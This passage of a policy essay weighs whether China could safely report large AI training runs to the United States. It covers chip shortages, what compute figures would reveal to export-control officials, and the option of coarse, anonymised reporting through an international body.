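China's shortage of advanced chips is public knowledge. Liu admits in Qiushi that the country is still catching up and faces a foreign technology blockade. Bessent claims that China is probably many years behind and has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence. But foreigners lack details that a complete report on training runs would supply, such as how many Huawei cards work reliably together or how long a large run takes on them.

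Even a short report can reveal more than it appears to. If China declared that a developer had performed 10^26 FLOP in exactly 100 days, an American analyst could estimate that the developer had around 29,000 PFLOPS of capacity. If the report also named the card, the analyst could estimate how many of those cards the manufacturer had delivered.

Companies face a more immediate danger, because a report that named a developer, its foreign data centre and its chips could give American officials the information they needed to impose further restrictions. If the chips had been acquired against export rules, the report would come close to admitting it. On 1 December 2026, the Commerce Ministry complained about American rules on the rental of computing power abroad and about Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups and their investors, according to 世界新聞網's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*. The ministry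 said that the rules were meant to hold back Chinese AI and that the United States had punished the start-ups without evidence.

If developers expected the ministry to forward their answers to Washington, they would have a reason to conceal runs from the ministry as well, and China's own records would get worse. Unlike the supercomputer operators, who could stop submitting, a developer legally required to report might file a misleading report instead.

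For now, a detailed report would probably do Beijing more harm than good. National totals, testing methods and notices of serious incidents are much easier to share, and are closest to what China has already published or agreed to discuss. Reports on individual runs might become acceptable if they left out most of what helps an export control officer. For example, China could report that an unnamed developer had completed a run of between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in the third quarter. The smallest run in that range would need an average actual throughput of only about 1,260 PFLOPS if it lasted the whole quarter, and the largest would need ten times as much. The run might also have taken only three weeks, so a foreign reader could not work out the size of the cluster.

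Such a notice would be much harder to check. An international body could keep the developer's name and the hardware details confidential and give the other government only the summary. The United States would probably also have to promise not to use the reports for sanctions. An American president would find that difficult to promise, and Beijing would have little reason to rely on it after the next election.
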